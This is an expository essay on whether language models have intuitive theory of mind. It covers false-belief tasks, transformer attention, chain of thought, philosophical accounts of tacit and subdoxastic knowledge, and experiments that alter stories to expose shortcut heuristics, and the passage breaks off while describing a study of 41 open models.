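# Do machine-learning systems have intuitive knowledge of other agents, and how can the claim be tested?

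## Background: predicting other minds, and what a network computes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and feelings, to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists often test it with a short story. Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves the key to a box. When Anna comes back to get the key, where will she look? Most adults say "drawer" without having to think. Anna did not see Ben move the key, so she still believes it is in the drawer and will act on that false belief.

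Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer questions about stories of this kind correctly without writing out any reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews studies in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 did about as well as people, and others in which small changes to the story made models fail. We would ordinarily say that people who answer "drawer" without deliberating have an intuitive grasp of other minds. Whether a network that gives the same answer has anything similar depends on how it computes that answer from the story.

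### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. The definition doesn't require the individual to make these inferences consciously or to be able to put them into words.

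The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in another a box stood in the way. After each tape the trainer gave her two photographs, one showing the actor solving the problem (by stepping onto a box, for example), and left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on one problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

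Premack and Woodruff considered three explanations. The first was that Sarah simply matched objects in the photographs to objects in the tapes, which they ruled out because every scene contained all the objects. The second was that she knew similar sequences of events from her own life and picked the photograph that completed the sequence. The third was that she inferred that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They favoured the third, but conceded that the experiment could not distinguish it from the second.

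Commentators on the article, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more basic difficulty, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) summarises. An observer can often predict what someone will do from the state of the world alone. Suppose that Ben never touches the key, and Anna comes back and looks in the drawer. An observer who knows where the key is, and who expects people to look for things where they are, will predict this correctly without any notion that Anna has beliefs. But if Ben moves the key to the box while Anna is away, she will still believe it is in the drawer and look there, while the same observer will wrongly predict that she looks in the box. A false belief is therefore a better test than a true one of whether an observer takes beliefs into account.

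The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into a test for children in 1983. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the version that became standard, in which Sally leaves an object, such as a chocolate, in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. These tests are called false-belief tasks, and the key story is one of them. Four-year-olds tend to pass, while younger children tend to fail, usually by naming the object's real location.

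Failure is harder to interpret. As Bloom and German point out, a child needs more than an understanding of belief to pass. In the key story, the child has to follow two characters, notice that Anna could not have seen the move, remember both the old place and the new one, and understand that the question is where Anna *will* look, not where she *should* look. A related test removes the belief but keeps most of these demands. Someone photographs the key in the drawer, Ben moves the key, and the child has to say where the key is in the photograph. Three-year-olds fail tests like this one too, so their trouble with the false-belief task may have little to do with beliefs. The photograph test distinguishes them from older autistic children, who pass it but fail the false-belief task. That pattern does suggest a specific difficulty with beliefs.

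The false-belief task also doesn't cover everything that theory of mind includes. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds wanted a parent's help to get a toy from a high shelf. They were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards its place if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Children of that age fail the false-belief task, yet these children adjusted what they communicated according to what the parent had seen.

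Bloom and German conclude that failing the task need not tell us much about a child or an animal, but that passing it does. Passing is much weaker evidence about a language model, because the model, unlike a four-year-old, may have learned from writing about the task. By Bloom and German's account, there were already hundreds of articles and chapters about it by 2000, and language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Keller and Eisenmann relay the criticism that GPT-4's training data probably included the published test stories.

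### From text to the next token

Given the words so far, a language model computes how likely each possible continuation is. Almost all current models use an architecture called the transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts in detail.

To convert text into numbers, a program first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", and each piece has an identification number. The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position in the text.

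These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs a revised version of each. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the text, so the key story produces different activations from a story in which Anna stays in the room. The network's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, stay the same for every text.

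A layer has two main parts. One of them, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately, so it cannot bring together things that the text mentions in different places. That is the job of the other part, attention, which is the route by which one position reads from another. It works as follows. From the vector at each position *i*, the layer computes three further vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* (this key has nothing to do with Anna's). The query at position *i* is compared by multiplication with the keys at all positions *j* up to and including *i*. The results become weights that add up to 1:

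$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. What position *i* receives is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

If the query at one position closely matches the key at another, the weight is large and much information flows between them. A layer runs several such operations in parallel, each with its own parameters, so one may link a pronoun to a name while another links a verb to its subject. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose initial vector may carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, attention can lead the network to drop the animal features.

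The restriction to positions up to *i* means that no position can read from a later one. In the key story, the activations at the word "drawer" in the first sentence are the same whether or not Ben later moves the key, because no information about the move can reach them. If the network connects the drawer with Anna's absence and Ben's move, it must do so at a later position. Suppose the text ends with "Anna will look for the key in the". The last token, "the", does not itself indicate a drawer or a box. Any information from the story that the network uses to choose between them must reach that position through attention, either directly from the relevant words or through intermediate positions that have already gathered some of it.

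After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from the input to these probabilities is called a forward pass. A program then picks a token, for instance the most probable one, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass with the longer text. The model produces its answer this way, one token per forward pass, and every pass goes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

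The parameters come from training. The network receives huge amounts of text and, at each position, predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would give the actual next token a higher probability. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Nobody supplies a rule about beliefs in the basic procedure. If a network learns to track what Anna thinks, it does so because this helps it predict text about people like Anna.

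For the same reason, knowing the architecture is not enough to explain how a model arrives at "drawer". Keller and Eisenmann stress that the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications are fully known, but the procedure that billions of learned parameters carry out together is not.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model can also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked about Anna, it might write, "Anna put the key in the drawer. She was away when Ben moved it. So she does not know that it is in the box, and she will look in the drawer." Developers now train many models to write chains of thought, often very long ones. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence that this improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations between things.

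Writing can help because of how information moves through a transformer. Within a forward pass, it moves up through the layers and, by attention, from earlier positions to later ones. It never moves back down, so the lower layers cannot use a result that emerges in the top layers of the same pass. If the model writes that result as a token, the token enters at the bottom of the stack in the next pass. Once the model has written "she does not know", it can attend to those words in any layer of later passes and build on them. The chain of thought therefore works as an external store for intermediate results. It also gives the model more computation. A model that answers "drawer" immediately has one forward pass in which to choose the word (if "drawer" is a single token), whereas a model that writes forty tokens first has forty more.

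The written steps are still only part of the computation. The network produces each token in the chain with a separate forward pass, and what it computes in that pass is not written out.

### An answer with no steps shown

Researchers study that hidden part by reading or changing the activations. To read them, researchers record the activations during a forward pass and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a given piece of information from them, such as where Anna thinks the key is. In a causal intervention, researchers overwrite some activations during a forward pass to see whether the answer changes as predicted, for instance from "drawer" to "box".

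If a model reads the key story and answers "drawer" at once, it may have recognised a familiar pattern. The story has the same plot as Sally and Anne's, and a network trained on many stories with this plot may have learned how they end, much as Sarah may have known how a sequence with bananas and a box continues.

It may instead have worked through steps inside the network, even if it wrote none of them down: Anna was away, so she did not see the move, so she still has her old belief. Keller and Eisenmann describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers' analysis of the model's activations indicated that it got first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, without writing "Texas" down.

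The model may instead have matched words. In the story, "drawer" appears in the same sentence as "Anna", and "box" in the same sentence as "Ben". A system could answer correctly by picking the container that shares a sentence with Anna's name, or by always picking the first container mentioned. Because Anna's belief is false, a system can't answer correctly by naming the key's real location, but it can still use either of these shortcuts.

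These possibilities need different tests. Suppose the second sentence about Anna's key is changed to "While she watches through a window, Ben moves the key to a box." The right answer becomes "box", although "drawer" still comes first and is still the only container that shares a sentence with her name. A model that relies on either of these cues will get this wrong. A model that gets it right may have recognised a more general pattern, in which people know what they have seen, or it may have worked the answer out in steps. Both can lead to the same word, so researchers need evidence about what happens during the forward pass to tell them apart.

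## What "intuitive" and "non-symbolic" could mean

People who build neural networks often describe them as intuitive. Geoffrey Hinton, in his *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel Prize celebrations, said that AI of this kind "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning." He did not define intuition there. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, in *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), quote the remark and list contrasts between intuition and reasoning. They class language models as intuitive because the models recognise patterns, respond fast, fail outside familiar domains and produce outputs that nobody can inspect. They say they mean this as a metaphor. But a system can have some of these properties without the others, as a pocket calculator is fast but follows rules, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the comparison.

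The claim that a network intuitively predicts where Anna will look for her key can mean at least three things. The prediction is *unwritten* if the network makes it without a chain of thought. It is *automatic* if it does not depend on representations that the network can report and reuse for other tasks. It is *non-symbolic* if the network does not compute it by binding values to variables and looking them up. Binding a variable means linking a role, such as "where Anna thinks the key is", to a value, such as "drawer".

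A short computer program shows that a prediction can have some of these properties without the others. The program keeps a table with one row per character and updates a character's row only when that character is present. When Anna puts the key in the drawer, the program enters "drawer" in her row. When Ben moves the key to a box in her absence, the program changes his row to "box" but does not change hers. To predict where Anna will look, it reads her row. The prediction is unwritten, because the program writes out no reasoning, but it is plainly symbolic. It is automatic if the table serves only to predict where people will look, but not if other parts of the program can read Anna's row, for instance to state what she thinks or to work out what Ben would have to tell her.

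### Intuition as recognition

The best-known scientific account of intuition comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), he imagines an expert cook whose friends ask how long a dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, then says she has no system and just uses her intuition. In Simon's view, a cue in the situation has given her access to the answer stored in her memory. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he writes. People likewise recognise a friend's face without being able to say which features they went by.

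In Simon's account, intuition is fast and its workings are hard to describe, but it can still be symbolic. He points out that programmers can easily reproduce recognition with productions, which are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A production for the key story might be "if person *P* put object *O* in place *L*, someone moved *O* while *P* was away, and the question is where *P* will look for *O*, then answer *L*". A system with this rule would recognise the situation and answer in one step, as Simon's cook does. To apply the rule, it would have to bind *P* to Anna, *O* to the key and *L* to the drawer.

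The account also doesn't make intuition automatic in the sense used here. The cook can't describe the process that led to her answer, but she can state the answer and use it to plan the rest of the meal. Similarly, most adults who hear the key story say "drawer" without deliberating, and if someone asks why, they can add that Anna thinks the key is still there. They can also use that thought to judge whether she will be surprised when she opens the drawer. They can therefore report and reuse the representation behind their prediction. So a network could resemble ordinary human intuition about Anna quite closely without its prediction being automatic.

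Recognition can also go wrong. Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they tried to establish when an intuitive judgement deserves trust, and settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill can meet both conditions, because illness produces early signs and she has seen many sick infants. A trader with a feeling about a stock probably does not, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted a change. People can't tell whether their judgement meets the conditions from how certain they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army,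 Kahneman felt sure that he could predict how officer candidates would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

A language model has practiced on an enormous amount of text, and stories contain valid cues to what their characters believe, such as who was in the room. But in the standard story, always picking the first container works just as well as using those cues. Practice in a regular environment makes good predictions likely there, but it doesn't determine which regularity the model has learned.

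### One network, short and long reasoning

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, effortless, involuntary thinking, which includes intuition and is often called System 1, from slow, effortful, controlled thinking, called System 2. Recognising anger in a familiar voice belongs to System 1, and multiplying 17 by 24 belongs to System 2. In Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton draws on this distinction to argue that early AI researchers went straight to deliberate reasoning and neglected the intuition and perception that people share with other animals.

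Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), explain many of the same observations without two separate systems. In their theory of human social behaviour, they assume that the brain contains a network that works much like a large language model, and that people act by completing patterns, as if answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" An intuitive response is then a short completion and deliberation is a long one, but both come from the same network with the same parameters. They credit William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo with an earlier version of the idea, from 2007.

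Their example is a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The short completion is "10 cents", which is wrong. A longer one sets up an equation for the price of the ball, $x + (x + 100) = 110$, and arrives at 5 cents. On this account, people who have to rehearse a string of digits while they think find it hard to deliberate because the digits keep interrupting the long chain of steps. They can still produce the short completion because it doesn't need such a chain.

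The theory also allows long chains of reasoning to become short, so a response that looks immediate can have earlier reasoning behind it. Leibo and colleagues hold that a sequence of steps repeated often enough becomes part of the weights, so a person with years of schooling may apply a rule of logic without effort. Hinton describes something similar in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. One of its networks suggests good moves immediately. AlphaZero trains this network on the results of a search that works through possible continuations move by move, so the explicit search improves the network's immediate suggestions.

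If this is right, "unwritten" is partly a matter of degree, and we can infer little from it about what goes on inside the network. A quick answer about Anna might come from a memorised ending or a well-practised sequence of steps. A long chain of thought does not guarantee reasoning. Leibo and colleagues describe someone with strong views on gun control who calculates the correct ratios from a table of crime figures, dislikes the result, and keeps reasoning until she has explained it away.

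However, the theory can't serve as evidence that language models share human intuition, because it assumes that people have something like a language model in their heads. It shows how a single network could produce both kinds of response, but not whether the short responses are automatic or non-symbolic in a given model.

### States that guide behaviour but go no further

The idea of an automatic prediction comes instead from philosophers' attempts to describe states that carry information and guide behaviour without being beliefs. In an experiment by the psychologist Eckhard Hess, men looked at two photographs of the same woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They tended to describe her as softer or prettier in the retouched one, although most reported no difference between the pictures. Something in these men registered the size of the pupils and influenced what they said, but it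 would be odd to say they *believed* her pupils were larger.

In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich called such states subdoxastic, meaning "below belief". He argued that they differ from beliefs because people can't normally become aware of their content and report it, and because the states hardly combine with beliefs to produce new conclusions. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a certain rule of grammar to understand sentences, and a linguist convinces her that any such rule would refute Noam Chomsky's theory of language. If she *believed* that her language had the rule, she would conclude that Chomsky was wrong. The state in her language system has the same content, but it doesn't lead her to that conclusion.

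Gareth Evans, in a paper published posthumously in 1981, argued that a belief can serve many different projects, whereas the state of a rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food serves only one. The rat just avoids the food. A man who believes the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but he may instead warn a friend or feed it to an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants.

This makes the claim that a network's prediction is automatic testable. Suppose a state inside the network makes "drawer" the likely next word after "Anna will look for the key in the". If that state has no influence on the network's answer when a user asks what Anna thinks, whether the empty drawer will surprise her, or what Ben could say to keep her away from the box, the network resembles Evans's rat. If the state influences all these answers, the prediction is not automatic. Some cases will fall in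 between, since a state may influence some of these answers but not others.

Evans still thought that states of this kind could amount to knowledge, which he called tacit. His example was a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has separately learned what each sentence means. Another has one piece of knowledge for each name and one for each predicate, and combines them. Both understand the same sentences. But if the second speaker forgets what a name means, she loses all ten sentences that contain it, while the first can forget one sentence and keep the rest. Martin Davies developed this into a causal requirement. To have tacit knowledge of what a name means, a speaker must have a single state that helps cause her understanding of every sentence containing that name.

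The example also applies to Anna. A network that predicts correctly for all hundred combinations of ten characters and ten hiding places may have a hundred separate habits, or it may have a state for "Anna" and a state for "drawer" that contribute to every prediction about either. Its answers to the hundred stories would be correct either way, so a researcher couldn't use them to tell which it has. The researcher would have to disable one state and see which predictions changed, or teach the network something new and see which other predictions changed as a result.

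### A human precedent: infants

Psychologists have argued for twenty years over whether human infants have something like automatic theory of mind. Children younger than about four usually fail spoken versions of the false-belief task. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tried a version that required no words. They showed 56 fifteen-month-old infants an actor who hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy moved to a yellow box while she could not see it. She then reached into one of the boxes, and the researchers measured how long the infants looked, since infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one, where she should have thought it was. When she had seen the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the green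 box.

Other experiments supported the same conclusion. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra (2007) tracked the eyes of two-year-olds as they waited for an actor to reach for a hidden ball, and 17 of 20 looked first towards the place where she wrongly believed it was. In a later study by Southgate and others, an adult put one toy in each of two boxes, and somebody swapped them. The adult then pointed at a box and asked for "it". If the adult had not seen the swap, seventeen-month-olds tended to fetch the toy from the other box, apparently because that was the toy the adult had in mind. This last result is the most interesting for the question of automaticity because the children used what they had registered to decide what to do, not only where to look.

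Some researchers took this to show that infants have the same concept of belief as adults, and that younger children fail the spoken task only because it also demands language and self-control. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) proposed instead that people have two systems for tracking what others think. One develops late and handles beliefs themselves, flexibly but with effort. The other is fast, present early, and tracks something simpler that they called registration, meaning who last encountered which object where. If Anna last encountered the key in the drawer, this simpler system can predict that she will go there without using a concept of belief.

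Their proposal is attractive because it predicts specific mistakes. Suppose Anna wants to open the safe but doesn't know that the key in the drawer also opens it. Somebody who understands beliefs will realise that she has no reason to look in the drawer. A system that only tracks registration can't represent her ignorance, because the key in the drawer and the safe key are the same object, so anyone who has registered one has registered the other. It will wrongly predict that she will look in the drawer. Experiments on infants and adults have found evidence both for and against such limits.

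The simple system would also be symbolic in the sense used here if it stored records of a person, an object and a place and looked them up when needed. A prediction can therefore rely on variable binding even if it is fast, early and unavailable to verbal report.

The larger problem is that many of the original findings have not held up. In 2021 a team that included two researchers from the 2007 eye-tracking study repeated it with 160 children in two places, using the original films. Only about half the children looked to the correct side, even in trials where the actor had no false belief, which suggests that the method does not reliably get children to anticipate anything. Several other large studies with children and adults also failed to reproduce results from anticipatory looking. In one case the effect reappeared, but it vanished when researchers removed a flaw in the design. Repeats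 of the looking-time and toy-fetching experiments have had mixed results. Researchers from both camps have since joined a project called ManyBabies, in which many laboratories agree on predictions beforehand and run the same experiments.

Children who pass one spoken false-belief task tend to pass the others, even when the tasks look quite different. Studies that compared the wordless measures with each other found no such consistent relation. If they all measured one early ability, they should agree better than this. Infants are therefore not a settled example of automatic theory of mind with which to compare a network. These results are also a reason not to rely on a single indirect measure, such as the probability that a language model assigns to one word at the end of one kind of story.

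### Symbols and overlapping features

The claim that networks are non-symbolic goes back to a dispute of the late 1980s, during an earlier revival of neural networks. Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that people use a "conscious rule interpreter" to follow rules they consciously know, and an "intuitive processor" to do most other things. He proposed that the intuitive processor is a network that represents a concept such as "coffee" by a pattern of activity over many units, rather than by a single unit. Each unit contributes a small feature that also appears in other patterns. He called this level subsymbolic. On his account, a description in terms of symbols and rules is only approximately true of the intuitive processor, just as Newton's mechanics is of matter.

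Hinton explains intuition similarly in his interview with Mounk. He asks which seems more natural, that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the other way round. Both are nonsense, but he says that most men in his culture immediately choose the first. He suggests that they do so because the features they associate with cats overlap more with those they associate with women than with men. On this account, they make the judgement without applying a rule. The example illustrates what a non-symbolic judgement would be, but it is not an experiment.

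Also in 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought that this picture left out something essential. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by saying that both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions. A network of associations might be able to represent only one of them. They argued that a network that could always represent both would just implement a symbol system in different hardware.

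What is at stake becomes clearer if the story has two people in it. Anna thinks the key is in the drawer, and Carl thinks it is in the box. Let the vectors *a*, *c*, *d* and *b* stand for Anna, Carl, the drawer and the box. A network that represented the situation by adding up everything in it would get the same total if the two beliefs were exchanged:

$$(a + d) + (c + b) = (a + b) + (c + d)$$

The sum contains all the right ingredients but has lost track of who thinks what. Smolensky answered this problem in 1990 by multiplying instead. He combined each role with its value in a table of products, formed by multiplying every entry of one vector with every entry of the other, and then added the tables:

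$$S = d\,a^\top + b\,c^\top$$

If *a* and *c* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying *S* by *a* gives back the drawer:

$$S a = d\,(a^\top a) + b\,(c^\top a) = d$$

Multiplying by *c* gives the box. The whole representation is numbers spread over many units, yet it binds Anna to the drawer and lets the network look up the value.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this is not real symbolic structure. The word "Anna" is a separate part of a written sentence and can have effects of its own, whereas *S* has no separate part that is the vector for Anna. One can follow them and require symbols to be separate parts, but for judging a network's predictions it seems more useful to ask whether the network links roles to values and retrieves them, since this determines how it handles new combinations of people and places. On that definition, a network that computes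 with vectors may or may not be symbolic. Simon made the related point that symbolic and neural explanations of thought can both be true of the same system, and compared them to Mendel's genes and the DNA that embodies them. Attention, which retrieves values by matching queries with keys, could well support something like Smolensky's lookup, but only experiments on activations can establish whether a particular model uses it that way.

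### What "knowledge" adds to "information"

The word "knowledge" adds conditions beyond those of "intuitive". The text of the story already contains information about Anna's belief. The network's activations may well preserve this information, and a probe might recover it from them. It would not follow that the network knows what Anna thinks, because a printed copy of the story also contains the information without knowing what she thinks.

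One condition is that the network must use the information. Suppose a probe can read "Anna thinks drawer" from a middle layer, but the network picks its answer by choosing whichever container came first. If a researcher overwrites the state that the probe reads so that it indicates the box, the network will still output "drawer", because its answer never depended on that state.

The other condition is reliability. Suppose the state does drive the answer but tracks the first container instead of Anna's belief. The two coincide in the usual story, so nobody will notice, but the network will be wrong in the version where Anna watches through a window. To count as knowledge of what Anna thinks, the state has to change when her belief changes and stay the same when only the wording does. It can sometimes be wrong, as Kahneman and Klein's nurse is, and how many errors are tolerable depends partly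 on what the prediction is for.

These conditions are deliberately modest. They do not require the network to be conscious, or to have beliefs about beliefs in any fuller sense that philosophers may require. They also apply equally to all three kinds of prediction. An unwritten, automatic or non-symbolic prediction may rest on a reliable state that the network uses, or on a lucky shortcut.

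## Checking that the system tracks minds and not surface cues

Before asking whether a network's prediction is unwritten, automatic or non-symbolic, researchers need to know whether it depends on what the character believes. A system that answers "drawer" because that word came first is not using knowledge of Anna, intuitive or otherwise. Researchers can test for this by changing Anna's belief while keeping most of the wording, for example by having her watch the move through a window.

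### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) started the dispute over language models by testing several of them on 40 false-belief tasks. Models published before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40%, roughly the same as children aged three and a half, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds.

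Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started with two of these stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When the text continued "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. In the other, which has the same plot as the key story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman changed each story in four ways that should have reversed the answer.

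| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes him | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The basket and box become a glass chest and a clear plastic box | box | 94% |
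| The cat sits *on* the basket, then *on* the box | box | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, we would suspect that it had memorised the small products, rather than call it 99% successful at multiplication.

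Ullman's own evidence has weak points. He altered only two stories and concentrated on one model. The story with the phone call still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which contradicts the call. In the transparent bag story, GPT-3.5 got a second question right. After "She loves eating", it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had first reported the opposite because his prompt contained an extra space before one sentence. The space alone made "chocolate" the likelier word, which is a strong sign that GPT-3.5 was not tracking Sam's beliefs.

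Kosinski then made his test stricter for the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of its 40 tasks consists of eight stories: one with a false belief, three closely matched ones in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solves a task only if it gets all eight right. The GPT-3.5 model that Ullman had tested solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. A model can't reach 75% by always assuming that the character is mistaken, so GPT-4's result is much better evidence than the original one.

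### How people do on the altered stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble people. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, giving a range of tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and a total of 1,907 people. The people and all the models scored close to 100% on ordinary false-belief stories and on new stories with the same logic but different content.

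Strachan and colleagues then tried alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly, as before, but the 757 people who read the altered stories also failed on half of the alterations. Readers may stick to the plot they know, or they may not consider what one can see through glass, and the experiment doesn't settle which. Either way, a model's mistake on an altered story counts against it only if people get that story right.

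### Newer models on altered stories

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories following Ullman's principles, because the originals may be in current models' training data. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on two stories for each of seven alterations. They gave full marks for a correct answer with a correct explanation and half marks for coming close.

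On five of the seven alterations, the models' average scores ranged from 85% (GPT-5) to 100% (Claude). Claude's average fell to 70% when the researchers turned off its written reasoning. The other two alterations were using transparent containers in the story where somebody moves an object and replacing "in" with "on". GPT-5 scored 50% on the first, and all other scores on these two were zero. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is away. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, though he would see the flower when he entered the room.

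De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same models did well when a container with a misleading label was transparent. Perhaps the plot in which somebody moves an object is so familiar that the models give its usual answer despite the altered detail. Or perhaps they answered as if the question were where Adu would look before he noticed anything. De Haan and colleagues did not give the stories to people, so we don't know how many people would make the same mistake.

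They also reprint results from a larger test by Hyunwoo Kim and others, which uses reworded Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 99.5% of the false-belief questions right but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief questions. This difference is not visible in their averages, which are 64% and 59.5%. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes that one can pass a false-belief task just by assuming the protagonist will be wrong, and o3-mini's scores are what that assumption would produce.

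### Four versions of the key story

A better test varies the belief and the wording separately. In the key story, Anna either leaves the room before Ben moves the key or stays and watches him. The last sentence either mentions her mental state ("Anna thinks the key is in the") or only her behaviour ("Anna will look for the key in the"). That gives four versions. The right answer depends on what Anna saw, and the choice between "thinks" and "will look" should make no difference.

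Here is how three shortcuts do on them:

| Version | Right answer | First place mentioned | Where the key really is | "Drawer" if the text contains "leaves" or "thinks", otherwise "box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna leaves; "thinks" | drawer | drawer | box | drawer |
| Anna leaves; "will look" | drawer | drawer | box | drawer |
| Anna watches; "thinks" | box | drawer | box | drawer |
| Anna watches; "will look" | box | drawer | box | box |
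| Average accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| All four right | | no | no | no |

On a test that contains only false-belief stories, the first shortcut would score 100%. With all four versions it falls to 50%, which anyone would recognise as the score of a guesser. The third shortcut is harder to catch because it averages 75%. A system that correctly works out Anna's belief in half of all stories and guesses in the rest would have the same average. But if we give credit for a story only when all four answers are right, the third shortcut scores zero on every story, while the other system scores

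$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 \approx 53\%$$

Joint scoring penalizes occasional slips heavily. A system that gets each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 81% of the time, and all eight of Kosinski's stories 66% of the time. Checking which versions a system fails helps distinguish random slips, which will be spread over all four, from the third shortcut, since a system using it fails the same version every time.

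Four versions still don't exclude every shortcut. A system that answers "drawer" whenever the text contains "leaves", and "box" otherwise, gets them all right. To catch it, one could let Anna leave but watch through a window, or keep the original story and ask where *Ben* thinks the key is. In both cases the right answer is "box", but this system would say "drawer". A more complicated word rule could always fit the enlarged set, but each new version makes it less plausible that a network has learned such a rule and more plausible that it keeps track of who saw what.

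### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) applied a larger design of this kind to 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. In one of their 12 stories, David puts wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Each story has 16 versions, because four things vary independently: whether the first character is present for the move, whether the last sentence says "thinks" or "looks for", which place is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. Each place appears twice in every version.

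The models did not write an answer. For each of the 192 passages, Trott and colleagues read off the probabilities of the two places as the next word and calculated

$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{old place}) - \log p(\text{new place})$$

A positive value means that the model favours the place where the character left the object. The results therefore concern unwritten predictions.

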